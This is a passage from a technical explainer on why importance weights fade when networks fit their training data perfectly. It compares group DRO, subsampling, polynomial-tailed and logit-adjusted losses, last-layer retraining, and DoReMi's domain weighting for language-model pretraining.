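The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the models trained with different weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weighting but different random starts. The 82% comes from majority votes among nine networks, which remove some of the random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable and the weighting may still have some effect.

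Cats and dogs may be distinct enough that the best classifier is the same whatever the weights, so Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. The best predictions for ambiguous images should then depend on the weights, but the network could still fit every training label, and the weights again had little effect.

Removing images from one class did have a lasting effect, as the example of points on a line suggests. The networks labeled more images as the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Weighting puts more emphasis on the remaining images but does not add data points where the missing ones were.

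Byrd and Lipton found similar results for text when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The weights affected the model's answers early in training but lost their influence with long training.

### Penalties, dropout and batch normalization

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. Dropout, another form of regularization, did not, even though it randomly switched off half of the hidden units during training. Byrd and Lipton suggest that the penalty keeps the parameters from growing large enough for the nearest points to dominate, while dropout does not limit their growth.

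The weights are hard to interpret because their effect depends on the strength of the penalty. A ratio of 4:1, for example, may not make one class count four times as much. Byrd and Lipton found no principled way to choose the weights and the penalty strength together.

Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between a network's layers, also preserved some effect of reweighting. A residual network (ResNet) still showed the effect after 1,000 passes with batch normalization, but not without it. The researchers could not fully explain this, because the final layer's parameters still grew large. Many image networks use batch normalization, so the effect of reweighting may fade less completely in practice than in the researchers' simpler network.

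In 2025, Vo repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment with ratios up to 128:1, 500 passes and three random starts. The effect of the weights was gone by about pass 230. On balanced data, an L2 penalty of 0.001 again restored part of the effect, but dropout again did not.

Vo then removed images from one class, giving imbalances of 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1, and weighted the smaller class to compensate. The weights did not correct the networks' bias toward the larger class, and adding the same L2 penalty made no difference. Vo suspects that these results may differ from the balanced ones because the number of training images varied. The weights were also milder than the strongest ones in the balanced experiment, and the penalty may have been too weak, since Sagawa and colleagues needed much stronger penalties in their image experiments. Vo ran each setting only three times, so this result does not show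 that L2 penalties generally fail under class imbalance.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to nonlinear networks under these assumptions:

- Every weight lies between $1/M$ and $M$ for some fixed number $M$, so no weight is zero or unlimited.
- The loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, as the logistic loss does.
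- The network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its parameters by $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$. This rules out the constant terms that most networks add in each layer.
- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and at a limited rate.
- The network separates the training data at some point during training.

One result concerns a loss with a small penalty on the size of the parameters. As the penalty approaches zero, the network that minimizes this loss approaches the largest possible margin relative to the size of its parameters, however the training examples are weighted. The result relies on demanding assumptions, including homogeneity and a limit on how fast the output changes as the parameters change. If the limit must hold for all parameter values, it conflicts with homogeneity in a network with two trained layers, because doubling the parameters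 doubles that rate.

The result also does not rule out an effect from the weights, because it concerns the lowest point of the penalized loss, which gradient descent may not find. For smooth homogeneous networks, gradient descent is only known to approach a stationary point of the margin problem, according to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026). Such a point need not have the largest margin, so different weights could lead to different stationary points.

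Several networks can also share the maximum margin but make different predictions. Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, studied very wide two-layer networks that choose treatments for patients, with weights based on the patients' outcomes. Positive weights did not change the maximum-margin problem, but they could affect which solution training reached.

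Xu and colleagues found that weights do affect the speed of convergence. For a linear classifier on separable data, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after $t$ steps is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\ln n + D(p^*\,\Vert\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \ln t}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\gamma^*$ is the largest margin. The vector $p^*$ gives each training point's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary, which is zero for points beyond the edge of the margin. $D$ measures the mismatch between these shares and the weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. The bound is therefore lower when the weights favor points close to the boundary. In the example on a line, the two inner points have equal shares, so a weight of 10 on one of them raises the bound.

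In Xu and colleagues' small experiments on artificial data, giving more weight to points near the boundary sped up training, which fits this result. Group DRO may have a similar effect when its high-loss groups contain many such points. It would then reach much the same classifier as ERM, but sooner.

### When the weights change during training

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so a theory of fixed weights does not cover it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) analyzes any method that gives each example a weight at every step, including ERM, importance weighting and group DRO.

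The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Each example moves the parameters along its input, and its weight changes only the size of the step. Suppose a model has two parameters that start at zero, and its only training example has input $(1, 2)$ and target 5. Every update is a multiple of $(1, 2)$, so the parameters always have the form $(s, 2s)$. The prediction is $s + 4s$, which equals 5 only when $s = 1$. A larger weight moves the parameters faster, but they still end at $(1, 2)$.

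The same reasoning applies to many examples if their inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many parameters as examples. The parameters can then reach only one point that fits all the targets, even if the example weights change during training.

The four main results that Zhai and colleagues proved all assume that each example's weight converges to a positive value and that the learning rate is small enough. The results for linear models also require the inputs to be linearly independent, and the results for networks require the gradients of the network's output at the start of training to be linearly independent.

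| Model | Loss | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|
| linear | squared | the same parameters as ERM |
| very wide network | squared | nearly the same predictions as ERM |
| linear | logistic | the maximum-margin classifier |
| very wide network with a weak L2 penalty | logistic | the same labels as a maximum-margin linear approximation of the network, except near its boundary |

The network results also require a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU, and a last layer whose weights start at zero. For squared loss, the difference from ERM's predictions shrinks at least as fast as the network's width to the power $-1/4$, so the network must be 16 times as wide to halve this bound.

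The proofs treat a wide network as approximately linear in its parameters. This approximation breaks down under logistic loss without a penalty, because the parameters grow without limit. Zhai and colleagues therefore have no result for that case, which is the closest to Byrd and Lipton's main experiment. With a penalty, the result applies only if the penalty is weak enough for the training loss to fall below a small value $\varepsilon$. Even then, the zone around the boundary where labels may differ has a width proportional to $1/\sqrt{-\ln 2\varepsilon}$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.000001 narrows the zone by only 45%.

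Their experiment without a penalty used a linear model, squared loss and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all ended with the same parameters, and group DRO's weights converged, as the theory assumes.

Group DRO with the size adjustment can violate that assumption, because its weights can keep shifting toward the smallest group. The weights of larger groups may then approach zero, which the theorems do not cover.

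In a later thesis, *Contextures*, Zhai (2025) still concludes that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the data distribution changes. The theorems alone support a narrower conclusion, because they assume long training without early stopping. In tests by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO with regularization or early stopping achieved higher worst-group accuracy than ERM. Zhai and colleagues reply that early stopping helps on some easy tasks but has not significantly improved results in real applications.

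### How slowly the weights lose their effect

The theorems describe a limit, and training may end long before a model gets close to it. Soudry and colleagues showed that, for almost all datasets, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving the distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The training loss shrinks much faster, in proportion to $1/t$.

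A calculation with only the two inner points on the line, at −1 and 1, shows how long a weight can matter. Give the positive point a weight of $k$, and use the loss $e^{-m}$ to keep the mathematics simple. If the parameters start at zero and the steps are very small, the boundary is at

$$x = -\,\frac{\ln(1+2kt)-\ln(1+2t)}{\ln(1+2kt)+\ln(1+2t)}$$

where $t$ is now training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Without extra weight ($k=1$), the boundary is always at 0. A larger $k$ pushes it toward the negative point.

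| Training time | Weighted training loss ($k=10$) | Boundary with $k=10$ | Boundary with $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.47 | −0.70 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | −0.13 | −0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

The classifier gets both points right from the first step. Yet with a weight of 256, the boundary is still 16% of the way from 0 to the negative point when the training loss has fallen to about one millionth. Fitting the data perfectly therefore does not by itself remove the effect of the weights.

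Larger steps do not necessarily solve the problem. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves convergence at the same $1/\ln t$ rate even for large constant steps. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), normalizing the gradient so that steps do not shrink with the loss speeds up convergence, but Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that it still takes many steps. They add that nobody has rigorously shown whether gradient descent reaches the largest margin, even for two-layer linear networks.

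The theory does not predict how many passes over the training data a deep network needs before reweighting stops mattering. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the differences between weightings began to disappear only long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. Some CIFAR-10 networks took up to 200 passes for their test accuracy to settle, while an earlier study of changing class proportions trained for only 10. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, but the models trained with the heaviest weighting needed more than 100 before their predictions stabilized.

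## Conditions under which reweighting works

The effect of the weights fades when a network fits its training data perfectly, its loss shrinks exponentially as margins grow, and the points nearest the boundary stay the same. Developers can change any of these conditions by stopping the network from fitting perfectly, using a loss that shrinks more slowly, or removing examples instead of weighting them. They can also apply the weights only to the last layer, which is often too small to fit the data perfectly.

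### Preventing a perfect fit

Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM and group DRO networks in three ways: to a perfect fit, with a strong penalty on parameter size, and with early stopping. These group DRO runs did not use the group-size adjustment. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
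| Waterbirds | perfect fit | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | perfect fit | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| | early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | near-perfect fit | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| | early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

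On CelebA, group DRO had no advantage over ERM when the models fit the training data perfectly, but its worst-group accuracy more than doubled with either stronger penalties or early stopping. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped, but stronger penalties gave similar or lower worst-group accuracy.

Regularization did not improve ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. The group weights influence which training examples a regularized network gets wrong. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ERM correctly classified 40.4% of the worst group's training images, and group DRO correctly classified 93.4%. The penalty also narrowed the generalization gaps, so group DRO kept most of its training accuracy on new images.

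Waterbirds is a partial exception, because Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 16.9 points higher than ERM's even though both networks classified every training image correctly. Training may have ended before the effect of the weights faded. The networks also use batch normalization, which preserved some effect of weighting in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

Regularization lowers accuracy on the common groups. On CelebA, group DRO's average accuracy was 1.2 points lower with the strong penalty than at a perfect fit, and 2.9 points lower with early stopping. If blond men were the worst group at a perfect fit, their gain added about 0.4 points to the average, so the other three groups lost about 1.6 points with the penalty and 3.3 with early stopping. Early stopping gained 1.6 points more than the penalty on the worst group, but lowered average accuracy by another 1.7 points.

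### A loss with a slower decline

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that the loss function is what makes weights fade. The logistic loss has an exponential tail, which means that it is close to $e^{-m}$ for a large margin $m$. They replace this with a polynomial tail:

$$\ell(m) = \frac{1}{\big(m-(\beta-1)\big)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } m \ge \beta$$

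Here $\beta$ is the margin at which the tail begins, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the loss falls. Below $\beta$ the loss can have another form, such as a scaled logistic loss. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, the loss is $1/m$ once the margin $m$ exceeds 1.

With an exponential tail, a weight of $k$ in effect only subtracts $\ln k$ from the margin. With the loss $1/m$, it divides the margin by $k$:

$$\frac{k}{m} = \frac{1}{m/k}$$

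The effect of a weight is proportional to the margin, so it does not fade as margins grow. A weight of 10 makes a margin of 1,000 count as 100, and a margin of 1,000,000 count as 100,000.

Wang and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers on separable data. With small enough steps, gradient descent approaches the direction that minimizes $\sum_i w_i/m_i^\alpha$, where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$ and $m_i$ is its margin when the parameter vector has length 1. Unlike the maximum-margin classifier, this limit depends on the weights.

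In the earlier example with points at −1 and 1 on a line, if the positive point has weight $k$ and the loss is $1/m$, the positive point's margin in the limit is $k^{1/3}$ times the negative point's. A weight of 8 therefore makes the positive point's margin twice the negative point's and puts the boundary at −0.33. A weight of 10 puts the boundary at −0.37, and a weight of 256 puts it at −0.73.

### Why the best weight is near the cube of the imbalance

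The same cube root determines how large the weights should be. Wang and colleagues analyze two classes in a space with far more dimensions than training examples. The common class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the rare one, but the two are equally frequent in the test data. Their guarantee for the loss $1/m$ requires a weight between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$ on rare examples. When $\tau$ is 10, that range is 500 to 2,000, compared with the usual weight of 10.

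A simplified version of the argument has three steps:

1. The gradient of $w/m$ has size $w/m^2$, so this is how strongly an example with weight $w$ pulls on the parameters.
2. With so many dimensions, the examples' inputs are nearly perpendicular, and training on one example barely changes another's margin. Each margin is then proportional to the example's own pull, so $m \propto w/m^2$. This means that both the margin and the pull are proportional to $w^{1/3}$.
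3. The rare class has $1/\tau$ as many examples, so each must pull $\tau$ times as hard for the classes to have equal influence. This requires $w^{1/3}=\tau$, or $w=\tau^3$.

When common examples outnumber rare ones ten to one, a weight of 10 gives each rare example only 2.15 times the influence of a common one. Giving it 10 times the influence takes a weight of 1,000.

In this setting, all examples have about equal influence on the maximum-margin classifier, so the common class has about $\tau$ times the influence of the rare class. Wang and colleagues proved that the classifier's test error is at least 1/8 once the imbalance is large enough relative to the separation between the classes. Since the test data are balanced, at least a quarter of the rare class would be misclassified if the common class had no errors. In some of the same settings, the test error of a classifier trained with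 the weighted polynomial loss approaches zero as the problem grows.

They also trained networks without regularization to 100% training accuracy on two tasks. One was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs. The other used 2% of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group. Weighted polynomial loss was more accurate than weighted cross-entropy on both tasks, by up to 9 points. Raising the weights to a higher power further improved accuracy with the polynomial loss but left it largely unchanged with cross-entropy.

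These experiments used the largest powers that still allowed stable training, 1.5 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA, instead of the cube. At tenfold imbalance, a power of 1.5 gives a weight of about 32, while the cube gives 1,000.

The main comparisons use average accuracy on balanced test sets, which does not show how much accuracy the common groups lost. In a simulation with a linear classifier, the cubed weight made the errors on the two classes almost equal.

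### Adding to scores and multiplying them

Another approach changes the classifier's scores, called logits, inside the loss. For two classes, such a loss can have the form

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\,a_y-\Delta_y m}\big)$$

where the constants $a_y$ and $\Delta_y$ depend on the example's class. The additive term $a_y$ works like a weight: for a large margin, setting it to $\ln k$ has the same effect as a weight of $k$. Wang and colleagues note that additive changes are therefore ineffective without regularization or early stopping.

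The multiplier $\Delta_y$ has a lasting effect. If it is 1/2 for the rare class and 1 for the common class, a rare example needs twice the margin to reach the same loss. On the line, with the positive point as the rare class, the boundary approaches −0.33. A weight of 8 with the loss $1/m$ gives the same result.

A small multiplier can be counterproductive early in training, when margins are near zero. Without an additive term, a multiplier of 1/2 then halves the rare class's gradient. An additive term can compensate. In 2021, Kini and colleagues proposed the vector-scaling loss, which combines the multiplier and the additive term. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, credit that work with showing that such a loss can overcome the failure of weights in models with more dimensions than examples.

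The multipliers are hard to choose. When Wang and colleagues searched the published range of settings for the vector-scaling loss, its accuracy on cats and dogs was 58.6%. A wider search raised this by 10 points, to about 2 points above the polynomial loss. On CelebA the two losses performed about equally. When they combined each loss with group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 8 points higher with the polynomial loss.

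### Removing examples from common groups

Subsampling discards examples at random until the classes or groups are equal in size. Unlike reweighting, it can remove the training points nearest the maximum-margin boundary and so move the boundary.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) shows that throwing away data can reduce worst-group error when the data have tails. A larger sample usually contains more extreme values. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9.

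Suppose a common class has 10,000 examples centered at −4, a rare class has 100 centered at 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The common example closest to the rare class is typically at about −0.15, and the rare example closest to the common class is typically at about 1.49. The maximum-margin boundary is halfway between them, at about 0.67, which is too close to the rare class. Keeping only 100 common examples moves the typical boundary to 0.

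| Training data | Boundary | Errors per million, common class | Errors per million, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| all examples | 0.67 | 1.5 | 440 |
| equal classes | 0 | 32 | 32 |

The common class's error rate rises about twentyfold but stays very low. Subsampling helps little if the data have no tails. With a uniform distribution, for example, even a modest sample reaches almost to the edge, so a larger one doesn't extend much further.

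When the data contains a shortcut, the more extreme examples in the common groups tilt the decision boundary rather than shift it, so the classifier relies more on the shortcut. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that balancing the groups in this setting lowers worst-group error, provided the most extreme examples in the common groups lie far enough beyond those in the rare groups.

### Subsampling and weighting on four datasets

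*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* compares these methods on the three standard datasets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not, where the shortcut is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion or gender. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the best using validation data with group labels. "Weighting" here means sampling each class or group equally often. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent. The last column gives the change in the four-dataset average when early stopping and strong penalties were ruled out.

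| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Without regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | −9.4 |
| weighting classes | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | −6.5 |
| subsampling classes | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 | −8.5 |
| weighting groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | −12.0 |
| subsampling groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | −1.5 |
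| group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | −10.3 |

With careful tuning, weighting and subsampling groups worked about equally well. Without regularization, subsampling groups lost only 1.5 points and had the best average, 77.3%. Weighting groups fell to 66.4%, about 2 points above ERM. Group DRO fell to 70.2% but kept most of its lead over ERM. Its large advantage on MultiNLI may explain part of this, since training there lasted only seven passes.

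The researchers suggest that the shortcut in MultiNLI is mild because negation words appear in only a small share of the sentence pairs, so a network has to learn other features anyway. Fully balancing the groups removes this shortcut, but it also discards most of the data or, with early stopping, leaves much of it unseen. Group DRO can adjust its weights less drastically.

Subsampling the groups to equal size leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA. This makes training fast, with a median of 5 minutes per pass compared with 33 for weighting groups. It also discards nearly all the images from the common groups, but the comparison covers only worst-group accuracy, so it does not show how much accuracy the common groups lost.

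### When worst-group accuracy collapses

The same study found that worst-group accuracy under weighting and group DRO often peaked early in training and then declined. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, examined this decline in pretrained networks trained until their loss was close to zero. They balanced classes in three ways: subsampling (which they call subsetting), drawing from each class equally often (upsampling), and upweighting the loss on the smaller class.

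On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed with upsampling and upweighting, ending no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues think the networks overfitted the rare group within the rare class. In CelebA, class upsampling shows the network each blond person 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person, and blond men are few enough to memorize. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

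Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, found that balancing groups instead of classes also led to a collapse. This happened with both upsampling and upweighting on CelebA and CivilComments, and with upweighting on MultiNLI. With equal group sampling on CelebA, each blond man appears about 52 times as often as each non-blond woman.

Subsetting classes avoids this repetition but can remove a rare group within the common class. In Waterbirds, reducing the landbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and that group's share of the data falls from 3.8% to 2.5%. CelebA has no rare group within its common class, because non-blond men and women are about equally common. Subsetting its classes raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%.

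LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches in a mixture method:

1. Remove examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2:1.
2. Sample the two classes equally often from what remains.

On Waterbirds, a 2:1 ratio keeps about 2,226 of the 3,682 landbirds, and each waterbird appears in training twice as often as each remaining landbird, compared with 3.3 times under ordinary upsampling. The mixture had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (81.1%) and, at a 3:1 ratio, on CivilComments (77.6%). Subsetting remained best on CelebA (74.1%). Choosing the method by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, led to the same choices.

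A network can fit its training data perfectly without losing worst-group accuracy if the data are suitably balanced. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising as they made networks much larger than needed to fit the training data. Zhang reports that, with mixture balancing on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2% for a network with 3.4 million parameters to 81.1% for one with 88 million.

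### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining fits a new last layer to frozen ERM features, much as Kang and colleagues did, using examples held out from the first stage. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) notes that the last layer tends to have several orders of magnitude fewer parameters than the whole network. Retraining it therefore needs fewer examples, and it takes less than a minute once the features are stored. The method depends on the ERM features containing enough information about the true pattern.

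*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer on a held-out part of the training data can substantially improve worst-group accuracy even without group labels, but does not establish why. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the retrained layer approached a maximum-margin classifier that was fairer to rare groups. Their experiments did not support this explanation, because the layer converged to that classifier extremely slowly.

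The main cause was better group balance. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when they were more balanced. Some methods achieve this balance indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_y\, e^{-\gamma \hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability that the ERM network gave the correct label, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the weighting, and $\beta_y$ corrects for class size. With $\gamma=4$, an example with a probability of 5% counts about 37 times as much as one from the same class with a probability of 95%. Examples from rare groups often have low probabilities, but so do mislabeled examples, so this method can also amplify label noise.

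When Chaudhuri and colleagues retrained the last layer on groups of equal size, worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 36% to 83% and average accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. The common groups must therefore have lost about 4 points overall. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% and average accuracy rose from 89% to 93%. The Waterbirds average is probably a plain average over the test images, so the common groups may not have gained.

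### How the best last-layer weight depends on dimension

Stromberg and colleagues studied weights for a last layer that cannot separate its training data. Their theory assumes two classes with normally distributed features, squared loss, and large numbers of both features and examples. Write $d$ for the number of features and $n_c$ and $n_r$ for the numbers of common and rare examples. Their formula for the weight that equalizes the two classes' errors simplifies to

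$$\rho = \frac{n_c - d/2}{n_r - d/2}$$

This is the usual ratio of class sizes, with half the number of features $d$ subtracted from each. With 80 common examples, 20 rare ones and 20 features, the weight is $70/10=7$ instead of 4. If $d$ is small compared with both classes, the formula gives almost the usual ratio. If $d$ is at least twice the number of rare examples, no weight can equalize the errors.

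The next table shows error rates in percent, calculated from the paper's equations for these proportions with the class centers four standard deviations apart.

| Method | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| no weights | 1.7 | 9.4 |
| weight 4, the ratio of class sizes | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| weight 7, from the formula | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| subsampling to equal classes | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Stromberg and colleagues say their weight strongly outperforms the ratio of class sizes in this setting. By these calculations, it lowers the rare class's error by less than 0.2 points and raises the common class's error by about 1.4 points. A developer who cares about both classes might prefer a weight of 4.

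Subsampling does much worse than either weight here because it leaves only 40 examples for 20 features, which makes the classifier's direction less accurate for both classes. Subsampling is therefore most useful when a model can fit its data perfectly and the weights lose their effect, while weighting is better when the model cannot fit perfectly and examples are scarce. The boundary is not sharp in practice. Zhang found that on CelebA, retraining the last layer on a balanced subset gave higher worst-group accuracy than upsampling or upweighting.

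Using the formula on a real network requires an effective dimension, because many of the last layer's features carry little information. Stromberg and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, and counted how many directions captured 99% of the variation. They counted 3 for a hair-texture task on CelebA and 2 for telling airplanes from trucks. These counts give the following weights.

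| Task | Retraining examples | Ratio of class sizes | Weight from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| hair texture, 21% rare | 20 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| hair texture, 21% rare | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| airplanes and trucks, 9% rare | 20 | 10.1 | 21.5 |
| airplanes and trucks, 9% rare | 90 | 10.1 | 11.4 |

In the experiments, the best weight rose as the number of examples fell. The formula predicted that weight fairly well for airplanes and trucks and less precisely for hair texture. With 20 examples, only one or two showed an airplane, so the results varied widely between samples. Stromberg and colleagues call their measure of effective dimension rather heuristic.

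### What to expect in each setting

| Setting | Expected effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| perfect fit with cross-entropy and long training | weights have a small, fading effect | a weight only subtracts a fixed amount from a growing margin |
| group DRO with a strong penalty or early stopping | often a large gain for rare groups and a modest loss for common ones | the network must make errors, and the weights influence where |
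| ERM with a strong penalty or early stopping | rare groups may do worse | most of the training errors can fall on them |
| weighted loss with a polynomial tail | lasting, but may need very large weights | a weight divides the margin |
| additive changes to scores | fades like a weight | the added constant becomes negligible |
| multiplicative changes to scores | lasting, but hard to tune | the ratio between the classes' margins persists |
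| equal groups by subsampling | a gain for rare groups that survives long training | removing examples can move the boundary, but common groups lose most of their data |
| upsampling or upweighting with long training | can collapse after an early gain | the network probably overfits the few rare examples |
| weighted last layer with many more examples than effective dimensions | a lasting gain for the rare class at the common class's expense | the layer cannot fit every example |
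| weighted last layer with at least twice as many effective dimensions as rare examples | no weight equalizes the errors | there are too few rare examples for the number of dimensions |

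## Group weighting in language models

Group weights lose their effect when a network fits its training data perfectly. Language-model pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text, usually ends far from that point. The weights on different kinds of text can therefore change the final model and reduce its accuracy on the easier kinds.

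### Why pretraining stops short of a perfect fit

The same words can have several continuations. Suppose a phrase occurs equally often in legal and web text, and the next word is "held" 60% of the time in legal text and 10% of the time in web text. A model that can't tell the two sources apart does best on average by giving "held" a probability of 35%. Its loss on whether the next word is "held" is then 0.80 for legal text and 0.49 for web text. Group DRO would give legal text four times the weight of web text, which raises the probability to 50% and makes both losses 0.69. This lowers the loss on legal text by 0.11 but raises it on web text by 0.20, and more training does not remove the tradeoff. The tradeoff disappears if earlier words reveal the source, since the model can then make a different prediction for each.

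Pretraining also gives a model little chance to memorize. In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) trained models on The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, or domains. Each run used 200,000 batches of 512 passages, or at most about 105 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, The Pile has 200 billion tokens, so a run covered about half of it once. Their 8-billion-parameter baseline model had an average loss of 1.64 on held-out text, which corresponds to a probability of about 19% for a typical correct token. Its training loss must have been similar, because nearly every batch was new to the model.

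However, raising a domain's weight can make the model train on the same text repeatedly. *DoReMi* raised the share of philosophy papers from 0.27% to 2.74% of the training text. By the same estimate, the model would go through those papers about five times. Fine-tuning also often makes several passes over a small dataset, so the perfect-fit argument is more relevant to fine-tuning.

### Choosing domain weights by excess loss

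DoReMi uses group DRO to choose a mixture of text, and then trains the final model in the ordinary way on that mixture:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO. The weights follow the usual multiplicative update, but with each domain's excess loss in place of its raw loss.
3. Average each domain's weight over all the proxy's training steps.
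4. Sample a new training set in these proportions and train the large model on it.

The excess loss of domain $i$ is the average over its tokens of

$$\max\{\ell_{\text{proxy}} - \ell_{\text{ref}},\; 0\}$$

The reference loss has the same role as the calibration terms in other versions of group DRO. It roughly measures how predictable the text is for a model of that size.

Weighting by raw loss would favor unpredictable text. A string of random digits has a loss of at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ per digit, however long training lasts. Suppose the proxy's loss is 2.30 on such digits and 2.00 on news, while the reference model's loss is 2.30 on the digits and 1.60 on news. With raw losses and the step size of 1 that Xie and colleagues used, ten updates would multiply the weight of the digits relative to news by about 20. The excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's,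 is 0 on the digits and 0.40 on news, so ten updates with excess losses would instead multiply the weight of news relative to the digits by about 55.

Excess loss is also low for very easy text, because the proxy soon learns it as well as the reference model did. Xie and colleagues tested the two parts of the formula separately, favoring domains with a high proxy loss in one version and domains with a low reference loss in the other. Neither version matched the full method's accuracy on later tasks.

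Setting negative differences to zero makes the correction imperfect. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference model's on one token and 0.5 lower on the next, the average difference is zero, but it becomes 0.25 after the negative difference is set to zero. A domain where the two models' losses often differ can therefore keep some weight even if the proxy has nothing left to learn from it.

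### Gains on every domain, and a weak proxy

With a 280-million-parameter proxy, the share of general web text from Pile-CC rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture still had a lower loss than the baseline on all 22 domains, including arXiv. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 points higher, and it matched the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps rather than 200,000.

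A domain's share of the training data can be cut sharply without harming performance on it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the most predictable domains need few examples, and that the least predictable ones also need few because the best possible predictions for them are close to the nearly uniform predictions of an untrained model. More training on the domains in between may help all the others. This is a hypothesis. When the proxy and the final model were the same size, the gains were less uniform, and the new mixture lowered the loss on an average of 18 of the 22 domains across four sizes.

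The proxy itself is a direct test of group DRO in pretraining, and its results are much worse. The losses in this table are on held-out text.

| Size | Model | Average loss | Worst-domain loss | Domains better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | baseline | 2.32 | 2.39 | – |
| | group DRO proxy | 2.27 | 2.33 | 19 |
| | ordinary training on new mixture | 2.13 | 2.19 | 22 |
| 1 billion | baseline | 1.87 | 1.94 | – |
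| | group DRO proxy | 2.02 | 2.11 | 0 |
| | ordinary training on new mixture | 1.83 | 1.92 | 19 |

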